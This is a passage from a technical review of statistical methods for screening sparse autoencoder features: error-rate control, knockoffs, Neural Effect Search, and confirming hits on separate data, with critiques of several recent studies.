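Storey's method also compounds the error when p-values are too small. If the researcher treated residues as independent when the design effect was 10.9, as in the earlier protein example, only about 16% of null p-values would exceed 0.5, and the estimate of π₀ would be 0.32. The method would then treat two-thirds of the dictionary as non-null and triple the target, even though almost all of the features are null.

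### Tolerating a fixed number of false hits

A researcher who can tolerate a few false hits but wants to limit their number can control the k-FWER, the probability of k or more false hits. The simplest way is to use a p-value threshold of kα/m for m tests. The expected number of false hits is then at most kα, so the k-FWER is at most α. Like Bonferroni, this works under any dependence between the tests.

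It is also wasteful, since it guards against the worst possible dependence. A researcher can do better by estimating the dependence from the data:

1. Simulate the whole screen many times under the null hypothesis, keeping the correlations between features.
2. Record the k-th largest test statistic in each simulation.
3. Use the value that this statistic exceeds in only 5% of the simulations as the cut-off.

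With k = 1, this is the same idea as the shuffling that Dudbridge and Gusnanto used for genetic variants. The table below compares the procedures on the invented screen, where all tests are independent.

| Procedure | Dependence it allows | Threshold for p | True hits | Expected false hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm, 5% FWER | Any | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 28 | 0.05 |
| 5-FWER at 5%, simple threshold | Any | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 41 | 0.25 |
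| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% FDR | Any | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 45 | 0.4 |
| 5-FWER at 5%, simulated cut-off | Estimated from the data | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 59 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% FDR | Independent or positive | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 72 | 8 |

Benjamini–Hochberg finds the most real features here, but its advantage is less useful when the null features come in groups of 100 copies. The simulated 5-FWER cut-off then rises to about p = 0.00026, because the 199 null groups amount to far fewer than 20,000 independent tests. It finds about 68 real features with a 5% chance of letting in a null group, while Benjamini–Hochberg finds about 71 with a 16% chance. Losing about three real features seems worthwhile for a much smaller risk of adding 100 false ones to the list.

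The k-FWER also handles obvious hits better. If the full list has at most four false hits, any part of it does too, so the researcher can discard the trivial features afterwards without breaking the guarantee.

### Carlson's survey experiments

Carlson uses the simulated cut-off in a complete screening method for economists who have a few hundred written answers and thousands of features. The method adapts an algorithm by the statisticians Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf, which was originally justified for a fixed number of tests. Carlson proves that it also works when there are many more tests than answers, provided k stays small.

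Carlson simulates the null hypothesis by subtracting each feature's average, multiplying each person's row of data by one random number from a normal distribution, and recomputing all the test statistics. Every feature in a row gets the same multiplier, so correlated features stay correlated in the simulation. Dividing each statistic by its standard error stops common features from dominating the cut-off.

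In the final step, a language model reads the answers in which a hit fires most strongly and writes a short description of that feature. A second language model uses this description to guess whether the feature fires in answers that Carlson set aside. The share of correct guesses is the description's detection score.

The September 2026 draft applies the method to four experiments, all at α = 0.05:

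| What the treated group received | Texts | Features | Hits, FWER | Hits, 5-FWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert account blaming inflation on pent-up demand | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| A news article about inflation, of their own choice | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| A tweet whose author had read an article before taking a political stance | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Access to ChatGPT for writing a work email | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

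The economists who ran the first experiment coded the answers by hand for 16 themes and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points. Carlson's screen found a feature for words such as "consumer" and "demand" that rose by nearly as much. It also found changes that the hand-coding missed, including more talk of greed and of President Biden. Some of these changes were no longer significant under the stricter FWER control.

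The relaxed criterion mattered more in the second experiment. The three hits under FWER control included a feature for the word "a" or "an" before "result", and none had a well-supported description. The 17 hits under 5-FWER control included features for supply and demand, consumer spending and labour shortages.

Nearly all the gain came from allowing more false hits. A plain Bonferroni correction found 97 hits in the first experiment and three in the second, so simulating the dependence added little when k was 1.

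The 5-FWER guarantee allows up to four false hits. Four would be 2.5% of the 162 hits in the first experiment, but 27% of the 15 in the third. An earlier draft, from November 2025, reported a screen of 1,033 survey answers and 12,005 active features with two hits under FWER control and eleven under 5-FWER control. Up to four of those eleven (36%) could be false.

The earlier screen appears to use the tweet experiment, since setting aside 15% of 1,033 answers leaves about 879. If so, the same experiment went from two hits to five, and from eleven to fifteen. The dictionary presumably changed, because the number of active features fell by more than half. The error guarantee accounts for chance in who took part, but not for the researcher's choice of dictionary. Carlson recommends always using the same default SAE, which would remove that choice if researchers kept to it.

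Carlson's proof applies in the limit of large samples and requires k⁸ × (log pn)⁵ / n to approach zero, where p is the number of features and n the number of texts. For the first experiment, with k = 5, this quantity is about 400 million. Conditions like this are usually far stricter than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything at this sample size. Carlson therefore suggests a placebo test, which reassigns the treatment labels at random, reruns the screen and increases k until the screen produces too many hits. In the tweet experiment, k could exceed 1,700 before this happened, which is much better evidence than the theorem. A placebo test would be most valuable for the email experiment, which has only 138 texts.

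The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the descriptions are right. Carlson calls a hit well interpreted if its detection score is above 0.75. But if a feature fires in 5% of answers, a description that matches no answers scores 0.95. The method also allows precision and recall as scores, which would be safer for rare features.

For researchers who care about the share of false hits, Carlson shows how to get a stronger guarantee than the FDR provides. The researcher takes the R hits from a k-FWER procedure and adds the q features with the next-largest statistics. With 95% confidence, the share of false hits is then at most

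(k − 1 + q) / (R + q)

In the first experiment, this allows 13 more hits, and the researcher can claim that at most 10% of the 175 are false. In the tweet experiment, it allows no list at all for k = 5 and a 10% limit, because four of the 15 hits could be false, which is more than 10%. Starting from k = 1 keeps the five hits that pass the strictest threshold. All five concern reading or citing an article, so they amount to roughly one finding. Sequential selection methods try to address this overlap. The calculation makes it easier to choose k, but the researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

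### Knockoffs as built-in controls

The knockoff method tests whether a feature adds information about the label beyond what the other features provide, and it doesn't require p-values. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature, generated from the activations without looking at the labels. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does. In a valid set of knockoffs, swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The copy carries no information about the label beyond what the real features contain, so it serves as a negative control.

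The version of the procedure known as knockoff+ has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for every feature.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the features and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest t for which [1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t] / [the number with W ≥ t] is at most q. Every feature with W ≥ t is a hit.

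For a null feature, W is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates the number of null features with W at or above t. The procedure controls the FDR at any sample size and under any dependence between features, as long as the knockoffs are valid.

That condition is hard to meet because the researcher must know or estimate the joint distribution of the activations. The usual estimate of the covariances needs more inputs than features, so a dictionary of 20,000 features would need well over 20,000 labelled inputs. The 1 in the numerator also means that a 10% target yields either at least ten hits or none. Knockoffs therefore work best with a few hundred pre-selected features, many labelled inputs and a label that many features respond to.

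### Enkhbayar's film-review screen

Enkhbayar used knockoff+ for the film-review screen, with 4,096 labelled samples and features from Pythia-70M. Because it needed more samples than features, the study tested only the 512 most active of the 32,768 features. It fitted a logistic regression to these features and their 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that shrinks most coefficients. At the 10% target, the threshold for W was 0.158 and 129 features passed.

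Step 4 requires (1 + N)/129 ≤ 0.1, where 129 is the number of hits and N is the number of features with W at or below −0.158, so N is at most 11. If the knockoffs are valid, this imbalance between the positive and negative sides is strong evidence that many of the 129 hits carry information about sentiment.

The knockoffs are probably not valid. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances as the activations, but SAE activations are zero on most inputs and never negative. The third-strongest hit fires on about 5% of the samples, while its knockoff has a different non-zero value on every sample and is often negative. The two columns are easy to tell apart, so swapping them would change the joint distribution.

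This could push the error rate above 10%. If sentiment depends on some features in a way that a logistic regression cannot represent, a null feature related to them may pick up part of what the regression missed. Its knockoff may pick up less, because it reproduces only the covariances. Null features would then tend to have positive W, and the count on the negative side would underestimate the false hits. The size of the effect is unknown. The abstract acknowledges the normal approximation, but the paper also claims that the method does not assume normality, which is wrong for knockoffs built this way.

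Planted nulls would have tested this. A researcher can invent labels that depend on 100 chosen features, run the whole procedure on the real activations, and count the hits outside the 100. Repeating this with different labels would give a direct estimate of the FDR. The paper reports no such test and no results on held-out data. It measures prediction only on the training samples, where accuracy is 77.4%. It attributes this accuracy in one place to a model with just the 129 selected features, and in another to the model with all the features and knockoffs.

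Selecting features on W guarantees a gap between the selected and rejected ones, though the paper also offers this gap as evidence. In the paper, the selected features' average W is 5.4 times the rejected features' average absolute W, and Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, is 1.79. Taking the top quarter of pure normal noise gives a ratio of about 2 and, by the same formula, a Cohen's d of about 2.7, which is larger than the paper's.

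The claim that 25% of the features are real and 75% are noise doesn't follow from the result. A real feature can miss the threshold because the test lacks power, or because the regression used a similar feature instead. The signs of W suggest that more than 25% are real. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive W and 180 did not. If null features split evenly between these two groups, at most about 360 are null, which leaves at least 150 real ones. This estimate depends on the same doubtful knockoffs, but it uses the paper's own assumptions.

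"Real" also has a narrow meaning here, because the test compares each feature with only the 511 others in the set. A hit could be a stand-in for one of the 32,256 features that Enkhbayar dropped. The paper suggests researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 hits are false, but the 10% limit applies only to the average over repetitions.

Enkhbayar describes features with strongly negative W (the lowest was −0.445) as "actively misleading" and says that an ordinary correlation screen would select them. A negative W means only that the knockoff got a larger coefficient than the feature. Valid knockoffs carry no information about the label beyond what the features provide, so the most likely reason is chance. The method relies on null features producing negative values about as often as equally large positive ones. The paper reports no correlations between these features and sentiment,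 so it doesn't show that a correlation screen would select them.

The paper used only one random seed, so a simple way to settle this is to generate new knockoffs several times. If the strongly negative features are noise, different ones should appear each time. If the same five recur, the normal approximation probably fits them badly. Repeating the draw would also show how many of the 129 hits depend on the seed.

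## Handling features that overlap or are entangled

Corrections for multiple testing limit false positives that arise by chance. A feature with a real relation to the label still counts as a true hit, however weak or indirect that relation is. When features overlap, one real effect can therefore produce many hits from features that only weakly reflect it, and collecting more data makes the list of hits longer.

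### Why more data can make a corrected screen worse

Suppose a randomized treatment changes a single concept in people's written answers. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, one tracks that concept and rises by half a standard deviation. Because the features are entangled, another 999 that mainly track other things also respond slightly to this concept, and each rises by 0.05 standard deviations. The remaining 9,000 do not change.

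With n participants split evenly between two arms (treated and control), the difference between the arms has a standard error of 2/√n standard deviations. A leaking feature therefore has an expected test statistic of

z = 0.05 × √n / 2

The Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 features is 5 × 10⁻⁶, or |z| of about 4.56. The expected statistic reaches this cut-off at n = (2 × 4.56 / 0.05)², or about 33,000 participants. With that many participants, each leaking feature has an even chance of becoming a hit.

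| Participants | Leaking features expected to pass Bonferroni |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 19 |
| 33,000 | 490 |
| 100,000 | 999 |

The feature that tracks the concept passes more than 99% of the time in every row. A researcher with 1,000 participants therefore usually gets one hit, the right one, while a researcher with 100,000 gets a thousand hits that all reflect the same finding. Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% FDR starts accepting leaks at smaller sample sizes, and would accept about 350 of them at 10,000 participants.

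A stricter threshold only means that these hits need a larger sample to appear, because the treatment really did change the features. Correcting for ten million tests instead of 10,000 raises the sample size at which each has a 50% chance of appearing from 33,000 participants to about 55,000.

In this example, ignoring effects below, say, 0.2 standard deviations would remove the 999 leaks from the main effect. But if the treatment also had a rare side effect that moved its own feature by 0.04 standard deviations, that feature would rank below the leaks and be discarded with them.

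### The formal result

*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) analyses this problem for randomized trials that record images or video without deciding in advance which outcome to measure. For each concept k that the treatment affects, it defines a vector v_k whose j-th entry is the change in feature j's average activation when concept k goes from absent to present. The leakage set contains every feature for which this change is at least ε in absolute value for at least one affected concept. The leakage index ρ is the share of the dictionary in that set.

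If the treatment has a non-zero effect on the features in the leakage set, the probability that all of them become hits provably approaches 1 as the number of participants n grows, with or without a Bonferroni correction. The expected statistic for feature j is √n × τ_j / σ, where τ_j is the treatment effect on the feature and σ its noise. As n grows, this increases without limit, while the Bonferroni cut-off for m features stays near √(2 log m). The statistic also outgrows the cut-off if n stays fixed and the treatment gets stronger. According to the theorem, the number of hits approaches ρm, but it can go higher because leaks smaller than ε also pass eventually.

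### Neural Effect Search

Mencattini and colleagues propose a procedure called Neural Effect Search, which removes each effect it finds before looking for the next:

1. Test every feature for a difference between the treated and control groups, with a Bonferroni correction.
2. Among the features that pass, select the one with the largest estimated effect.
3. Divide the inputs into strata according to whether the selected feature is above or below its median, ignoring which inputs were treated.
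4. Within each stratum, compare treated and control inputs on every remaining feature. Average the differences over the strata, weighted by size, and test the result.
5. Select the largest effect that passes, stratify on both selected features, and repeat until nothing passes.

They also recommend an optional adjustment that subtracts from each tested feature the part that the selected features predict, separately in each arm. In their experiments, this improved precision when the sample or the effect was small.

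Suppose the treatment raises the share of answers that mention a concept from 30% to 70%, and a leaking feature is 0.1 higher on average in answers that mention it. The treatment then raises the leaking feature's average by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Stratifying by the selected feature removes this difference if that feature is active exactly when an answer mentions the concept, because the answers within each stratum then either all mention it or all don't. Otherwise, some of the difference can remain.

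If the selected feature misclassifies 10% of the answers, however, the concept is still 16 percentage points more common among treated answers within each stratum. The leaking feature still differs by 0.016, or 40% of the original leak, and this difference would become significant again with about six times as many participants.

Stratifying on something that the treatment has changed can also create spurious differences. Suppose the selected feature fires on hats and sometimes on dark hair, and the treatment makes hats more common. Among images where the feature is active, a smaller share of the control images show hats, so a larger share must show dark hair. A feature for dark hair would then seem less active under treatment, even though the treatment did not change hair color.

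Mencattini and colleagues' guarantee therefore needs several assumptions:

- Researchers randomized the treatment, and one participant's treatment does not affect another participant.
- The model's activity retains the information about the affected concepts.
- Each affected concept has its own main feature, and the largest effect in the dictionary always belongs to one of these main features.
- Stratifying on the selected features removes their leaks, apart from a small bias that vanishes once the search has found every affected concept. The bias must be less than half the margin by which the main features' effects exceed the leaks.

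Researchers can't check the last two assumptions in a real trial without labels for the concepts that the trial is supposed to discover. If the assumptions hold and the researcher lowers the significance level as n grows, the probability that the search returns exactly one feature per affected concept approaches 1. Mencattini and colleagues state this result without the condition on the significance level, but a Bonferroni correction at a fixed 5% level allows a false hit in up to 5% of trials, however large they are.

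### The face-image benchmark

To test the search against known answers, Mencattini and colleagues simulated trials with CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They assigned each simulated participant to treatment or control by coin toss, randomly chose whether the person would have glasses, a hat and a smile, and picked a real photograph with that combination. The treatment raised the probability of glasses and of a hat by up to 80 percentage points and did not affect smiling.

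Researchers trained an SAE with 9,216 features on the activations of SigLIP, an image model. The best single feature for detecting hats had an F1 of 0.84, and the best for glasses had 0.75. The researchers treated these two features as the correct answers and counted any other feature as an error.

With large samples or strong effects, every method found both features. But the precision of ordinary t-tests fell sharply as power increased, and Bonferroni and FDR corrections did not prevent this. Neural Effect Search kept its precision high. When every method had to return exactly two features, the others found the strongest effect but then usually picked a feature that reflected leakage from it instead of the second effect. When the treatment had no effect, Neural Effect Search and the corrected tests returned no features.

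Mencattini and colleagues also tried lasso regression, which predicts the treatment from all the features at once and shrinks most coefficients to zero. With enough data, it found both features and did slightly better than testing features separately, but its precision was still poor. They suggest that uncorrected tests may be preferable in the weakest trials, those with 30 participants or an effect of 10 percentage points, because leaks are not yet a problem and statistical power is low.

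The results held for dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features and for two SAEs retrained with new random seeds, but not for a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Its best hat feature had an F1 of only 0.27 and seemed to respond to anything on top of the head. The search had almost no precision on this SAE, but the benchmark was hardly meaningful because the dictionary had no clear hat feature to find.

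The scoring favours methods that return one feature per concept. A second feature that fires on hats would count as an error, even though it would normally be considered a hat feature. That makes sense if the aim is a short list for a biologist to read. But because such features count as errors, the low precision of the corrected tests doesn't mean that most of their hits were due to chance.

### The ant trial

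Mencattini and colleagues then applied the search to a real experiment on how ant colonies defend themselves against disease. Biologists had randomly exposed ants from one colony to a treatment or a control substance and filmed them in groups of three, producing 44 videos. Mencattini's team ran each frame through an image model called DINOv2 and trained an SAE with 4,608 features on the model's output.

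The search did not use a Bonferroni correction because the trial was so small. With 44 independent videos, a feature would need an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations to have a 50% chance of passing a corrected test. The search returned two features.

One feature responded to grooming, with an F1 of 0.398. It is a weak detector, but it was the best of all 4,608 features for grooming, and biologists already knew that the treatment affected grooming. A feature picked at random would have only a 1 in 4,608 chance of being the best, so this hit is unlikely to be luck.

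The other feature responded to a black mark in the background of some videos, with an F1 of 0.568. By chance, all the videos with this mark had received the same treatment. Mencattini and colleagues regard finding the feature as a strength, because the method picked up a real imbalance in the data and an expert could easily dismiss the feature. Spotting the imbalance is useful, but the treatment didn't cause the mark, so the feature is a false hit as a claim about the treatment's effect. The expert could dismiss it only because a mark on a dish is obviously not ant behaviour. An accidental difference in how the ants moved would have been much harder to recognize.

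Two further details weaken the trial as evidence for the method. The main text gives the sample size as 44 videos, but the appendix describes the unit of testing as one value per frame. If the tests treated frames from the same video as independent, the p-values were far too small. The search also stopped after two features, which is odd because, without a correction, about 5% of the features, or 230, should pass by chance in the first round, and a similar share in later rounds. The method drops any stratum that lacks either treated or control inputs, so the search may have run out of usable comparisons.

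Mencattini and colleagues recommend using the method only to find hypotheses that experts may have missed, before someone labels the data and tests those hypotheses properly. The ant trial supports that use.

### Features that split as dictionaries grow

Even without leaks, it is often unclear how many distinct findings a list of hits contains. A larger dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from SAEs trained on a Google text-embedding model. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to text beginning with "a", including 96% of text beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature responded to only 24% of the "ab" cases, and a new feature responded to 87%.

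Splitting a feature into several reduces the power to detect a difference between groups. Suppose one rare feature has an expected z of 4.13, as in the invented screen, and a larger dictionary divides its inputs equally among four features. Each new feature has a quarter of the original difference between the groups and half the noise, so its expected z is about 2.07. Its power at p < 0.001 is 11%, versus 80% for the original. The chance that at least one of the four passes that threshold is about 37%.

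Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is partly an artefact of allowing too few active features per text. In their experiments, the broad "a" feature weakened in middle-sized dictionaries and recovered in much larger ones, but it no longer weakened when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest. They also found that about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. This is reassuring for common concepts, but it covers only about 2,900 features. Their theory predicts that dictionaries find the most common concepts first, so a rare disease marker may be among the features that appear at some dictionary sizes but not others.

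### Features that change with the random seed

The seed problem described earlier also affects smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features matched between two 32,768-feature SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher studying legal citations could therefore find this feature with one seed and miss it with another.

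How consistently features reappear across training runs depends heavily on the training method. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and at most 64 active at a time. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In SAEs trained with an activation penalty instead of a fixed limit, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed the model's activity less accurately.

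Newer methods try to produce more stable dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights, which raised the share of live features common to three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also shut down most of the dictionary, in one setting cutting live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features in that setting therefore rose from at most 330 to about 600, a smaller gain than the percentages imply, although screening the smaller dictionary requires only about a tenth as many tests. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties the weights that activate each feature to the feature's direction, and reports closer agreement between seeds on a 65,000-feature dictionary.

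Researchers may also be able to identify stable features without training several SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted stability from six statistics of a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The classifier worked nearly as well on larger models of the same family but less well on GPT-2.

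These statistics don't use the screen's labels, so a researcher could filter the dictionary on them before testing, though filtering risks losing rare features.

### How ten copies of one feature distort the FDR

Suppose a dictionary of 20,000 features contains ten copies of one truly related feature, whose signal is so strong that all ten always pass. The other 19,990 features are null and independent. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% still keeps the average share of false hits at 10%, but the ten copies loosen the threshold, as the obvious hits did in the earlier example.

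| | One copy of the true feature | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average false share, counting features | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one false hit | 19% | 67% |
| Average number of false hits | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Average false share, counting distinct findings | 10% | 41% |

With ten copies, a typical list has ten true hits and one false one. The ten true hits are really one finding, so half of the distinct findings are false. Merging the copies after the screen doesn't help, because the false hits have already passed a threshold that the copies loosened. In the last row of the table, the copies are merged this way.

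Exact copies are probably uncommon, since Lim and colleagues found few near-duplicates within their dictionaries. But leaks and split features affect the FDR in the same way as copies and can be much harder to recognize as one finding.

### Choosing the unit of discovery

The researcher can define a finding as a group of features, a feature that adds something beyond the others, or a feature that appears in several dictionaries.

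| Remedy | Copies and split features | Leaks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine similar features before testing | Become one test | Remain | Unrelated features in a group hide a real one |
| Control the error rate over groups | Count as one finding | Remain | Does not show which feature matters |
| Test each feature given the others | One survives, or none | Mostly disappear if the main features are accurate | Needs many inputs |
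| Require a hit to recur across seeds | Remain | Remain | Discards rare features and does not catch lucky ones |

Researchers can combine features before testing by grouping those with correlated activations or similar directions, without using the labels, and then testing each group's total activation. In the splitting example, the four narrow features add up to the original signal, so the power returns to 80%. But if a group contains one real feature and nine independent null ones, summing them reduces the expected z from 4.13 to 1.31, and the power at p < 0.001 to about 2%.

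A group-level error rate is the expected share of reported groups in which no feature is related to the label. One simple way to control it is to test each feature separately, multiply the smallest p-value in each group by the group's size, and run Benjamini–Hochberg on the results. This has more power when one feature carries the whole signal (59% instead of 2% in the group of ten) and less when the signal is spread out (about 20% for the four split features). Either method would treat the ten copies as one finding and bring the FDR for distinct findings back to 10%.

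Neither method does much about entanglement. A feature that mainly tracks smiling but leaks slightly onto glasses will not be in the same group as the glasses feature, because their activations are only weakly related. Removing the leak requires a test that adjusts for the glasses feature, such as Neural Effect Search or the knockoff method. But when two features are identical, a knockoff test may select neither, as with the two ankle features earlier, and Neural Effect Search keeps one more or less arbitrarily. It therefore seems sensible to group near-duplicates first and then run one of these tests on the groups.

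Requiring a hit to recur across seeds checks that the feature doesn't depend on one training run, but it reduces statistical power. In an artificial dataset where 20 true features lay in the same two-dimensional plane, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the learned features reappeared only about 25% of the time. If a researcher requires a match in each of two further dictionaries, such a feature has about a 6% chance of passing, however strongly it relates to the label.

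Recurrence across dictionaries adds little evidence for the association itself, because each dictionary processes the same patients' data. Lim and colleagues found that matched features from different seeds had a typical activation correlation of 0.90. If a null feature reaches z = 3.5 by luck, a match with that correlation has an expected z of 3.15 on the same patients and will pass p < 0.05 more than 99% of the time.

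A researcher can pool the features from several dictionaries, remove the near-duplicates and screen what remains, rather than keep only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from the most stable features in such pools, and these reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries. If a search might depend on a rare feature, it would be better to keep the unstable features in the pool and accept the extra tests. In the invented screen, doubling the number of tests from 20,000 to 40,000 lowers the Bonferroni power only from 28% to 24%, whereas leaving a feature out removes any chance of finding it.

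## Confirming a shortlist on separate data

Correcting for the number of tests and grouping overlapping features gives a researcher a better list of hits. The researcher still needs to confirm those hits on other data, because the same patients or texts both suggested each hit and supplied the evidence for it.

### What an unconfirmed list can claim

In the invented screen, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% gives a shortlist of about 80 candidate features, 72 of them real. Before any follow-up, the researcher can claim that about a tenth of such a list is false on average. After a feature passes a test on new data, the researcher can say that this particular feature is related to the label in the population both samples came from.

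Researchers have long disputed whether a list of candidates needs any correction for multiple comparisons. In his 1990 article *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman objected that corrections treat chance as the default explanation for everything, when scientists do research because they expect nature to follow regular laws. He also thought researchers should be willing to pursue leads that turn out to be wrong, since a correction that removes false leads also removes real ones.

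Sander Greenland and James Robins replied in 1991 that Rothman was right if the aim is only to report the data. But many analyses have to end in decisions, such as which leads to pursue. For those they recommended empirical-Bayes methods, which pull each estimate towards the average of the set and pull the noisiest ones most strongly.

Rothman's objection is weaker for feature screens than for epidemiology. An epidemiologist usually has some reason to suspect each exposure in a study. In the hypothetical screen, 199 of every 200 features are null, so chance is a good default explanation and most findings on an uncorrected list are false. His advice still supports publishing estimates for all 20,000 features, so that readers can apply whatever correction they choose.

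Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, defend SAEs with an argument that relies on later testing. They respond to two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods. In one, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better on 113 text-classification tasks than classifiers trained directly on the model's activity. They answer that such tasks start from a concept the researcher already has, while SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. They argue that unreliable features matter less for this purpose, because once a researcher has put a concept into words, someone can label the texts for it directly and check whether it predicts the outcome.

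This is a good reason to tolerate a loose screen, but the check works only on new texts. A null feature that reaches the shortlist of 80 has an average |z| of about 3.8. If labels based on its description have a correlation of 0.8 with the feature, labelling the same texts gives an expected z of about 3.0, and the false hit looks confirmed. The check also needs a concept that a person or a language model can recognize. A reader can tell whether a headline mentions surprise, but if a protein feature matches no known annotation, there may be nothing to label.

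### One test on all the data or two tests

Suppose the researcher with 80 candidates collects a second sample as large as the first. The researcher now corrects for only 80 tests, so the threshold is 0.05/80, or p < 0.000625. Each real feature has a 76% chance of passing, so the researcher confirms about 55 of the 72 real features. The expected number of false confirmations among the other 8 candidates is 8 × 0.000625, or 0.005.

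The alternative is to pool the two samples and test all 20,000 features once. Doubling the data raises the signal of each real feature from 4.13 to 5.84 standard errors. At the Bonferroni threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the power is 87%, so the pooled test finds about 87 of the 100 real features, with the same 5% limit on the chance of any false discovery.

In a joint analysis, the researcher measures only the shortlist in the second sample but combines the evidence from both samples, z = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and tests the result at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A null feature must pass the same cut-off as in the pooled test, so shortlisting can't add false hits. Andrew Skol and colleagues showed in 2006 that in two-stage genome-wide studies, joint analysis almost always has more power than treating the second stage as a separate replication.

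| Rule for the shortlist | Features on it | Real features confirmed on the second sample alone | Real features found by joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 1,093 | 51 | 87 |
| p < 0.004 | 169 | 62 | 82 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 80 | 55 | 69 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 28 | 24 | 28 |

Testing on the second sample alone never comes near 87, and the loss is just as bad when the researcher splits an existing dataset. In the invented screen, a single Bonferroni test on all the original data finds 28 real features, while making a shortlist at p < 0.001 on one half and confirming it on the other finds about 12.

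The third column also supports Rothman up to a point. An uncorrected list of 1,093 features leads to nearly as many confirmed features as a corrected list of 80. So correcting in the first stage hardly matters if the second sample costs the same for any number of features, but it does matter when each candidate takes further work.

One reason to split the data is to save money when each candidate has to be measured separately. Geneticists, for example, could measure a few hundred variants in new people much more cheaply than a whole genome. Feature screens rarely save anything this way, because one pass through the model gives the activations of every feature in the dictionary. Carlson's framework, for instance, tests the features without a separate confirmation sample.

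A split is also necessary when the follow-up test is of a different kind, because the two tests' results can't be pooled. Guo and colleagues chose their features on 7,063 prompts and used a separate 1,755 prompts for all gradient calculations and interventions. Adding the second set to the first would have strengthened their correlational evidence, but it could not have shown the effect of switching a feature off.

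Splitting the data also protects against earlier analysis choices, including ones that nobody can count. If the researcher tried the 144 versions of the analysis described earlier, the pooled test has to correct for 2.88 million tests and finds about 58 real features instead of 87. If they looked at plots and dropped a hospital, they can't be sure that any threshold for the pooled data is right. The test of 80 fixed features on untouched data is valid whatever choices they made before it.

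### Why selected effects are too large

A feature reaches the shortlist if its true signal plus noise exceeds the cut-off, so the estimates for shortlisted features tend to be too high. In the invented screen, every real feature has a signal of 4.13 standard errors. Those that reach the shortlist of 80 have an average estimate of 4.59, which is 11% too high. Those that pass the stricter Bonferroni cut-off average 5.33, which is 29% too high. The overestimate is proportionally larger for weak effects. A feature with half the signal would rarely reach the shortlist, but when it did, its estimated effect would average almost twice the true one.

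This can leave the follow-up study underpowered. If the researcher trusts the estimates for the 28 Bonferroni hits and plans a second sample to confirm each with 80% power, the calculation gives a sample only 55% as large as the first. The true power is then about 48%, so about half of the real features fail to replicate.

The estimates from the second sample don't have this bias if the researcher reports them for all 80 candidates. Reporting only the candidates that pass the second test brings back the selection bias, and would make the confirmed features in the invented screen look about 10% stronger than they are. Without a second sample, the researcher can use empirical-Bayes shrinkage, though it relies on a good model of how effects vary across the dictionary.

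### Naming a feature adds another error

A researcher who finds that feature 8,112 predicts good reviews will usually have a language model describe the feature from texts that activate it. The hypothesis is then about the description, whereas the screen tested the feature itself. Enkhbayar makes a related point that automated scores for descriptions measure how good the explanation is and can't distinguish a genuine feature from a spurious one.

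Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, put a limit on how much a description can lose. Let Z record whether the feature fires on a text and Ẑ whether the text contains the described concept. The strength S of either is the difference in the average outcome between texts that have it and texts that don't, ignoring the sign. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

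|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

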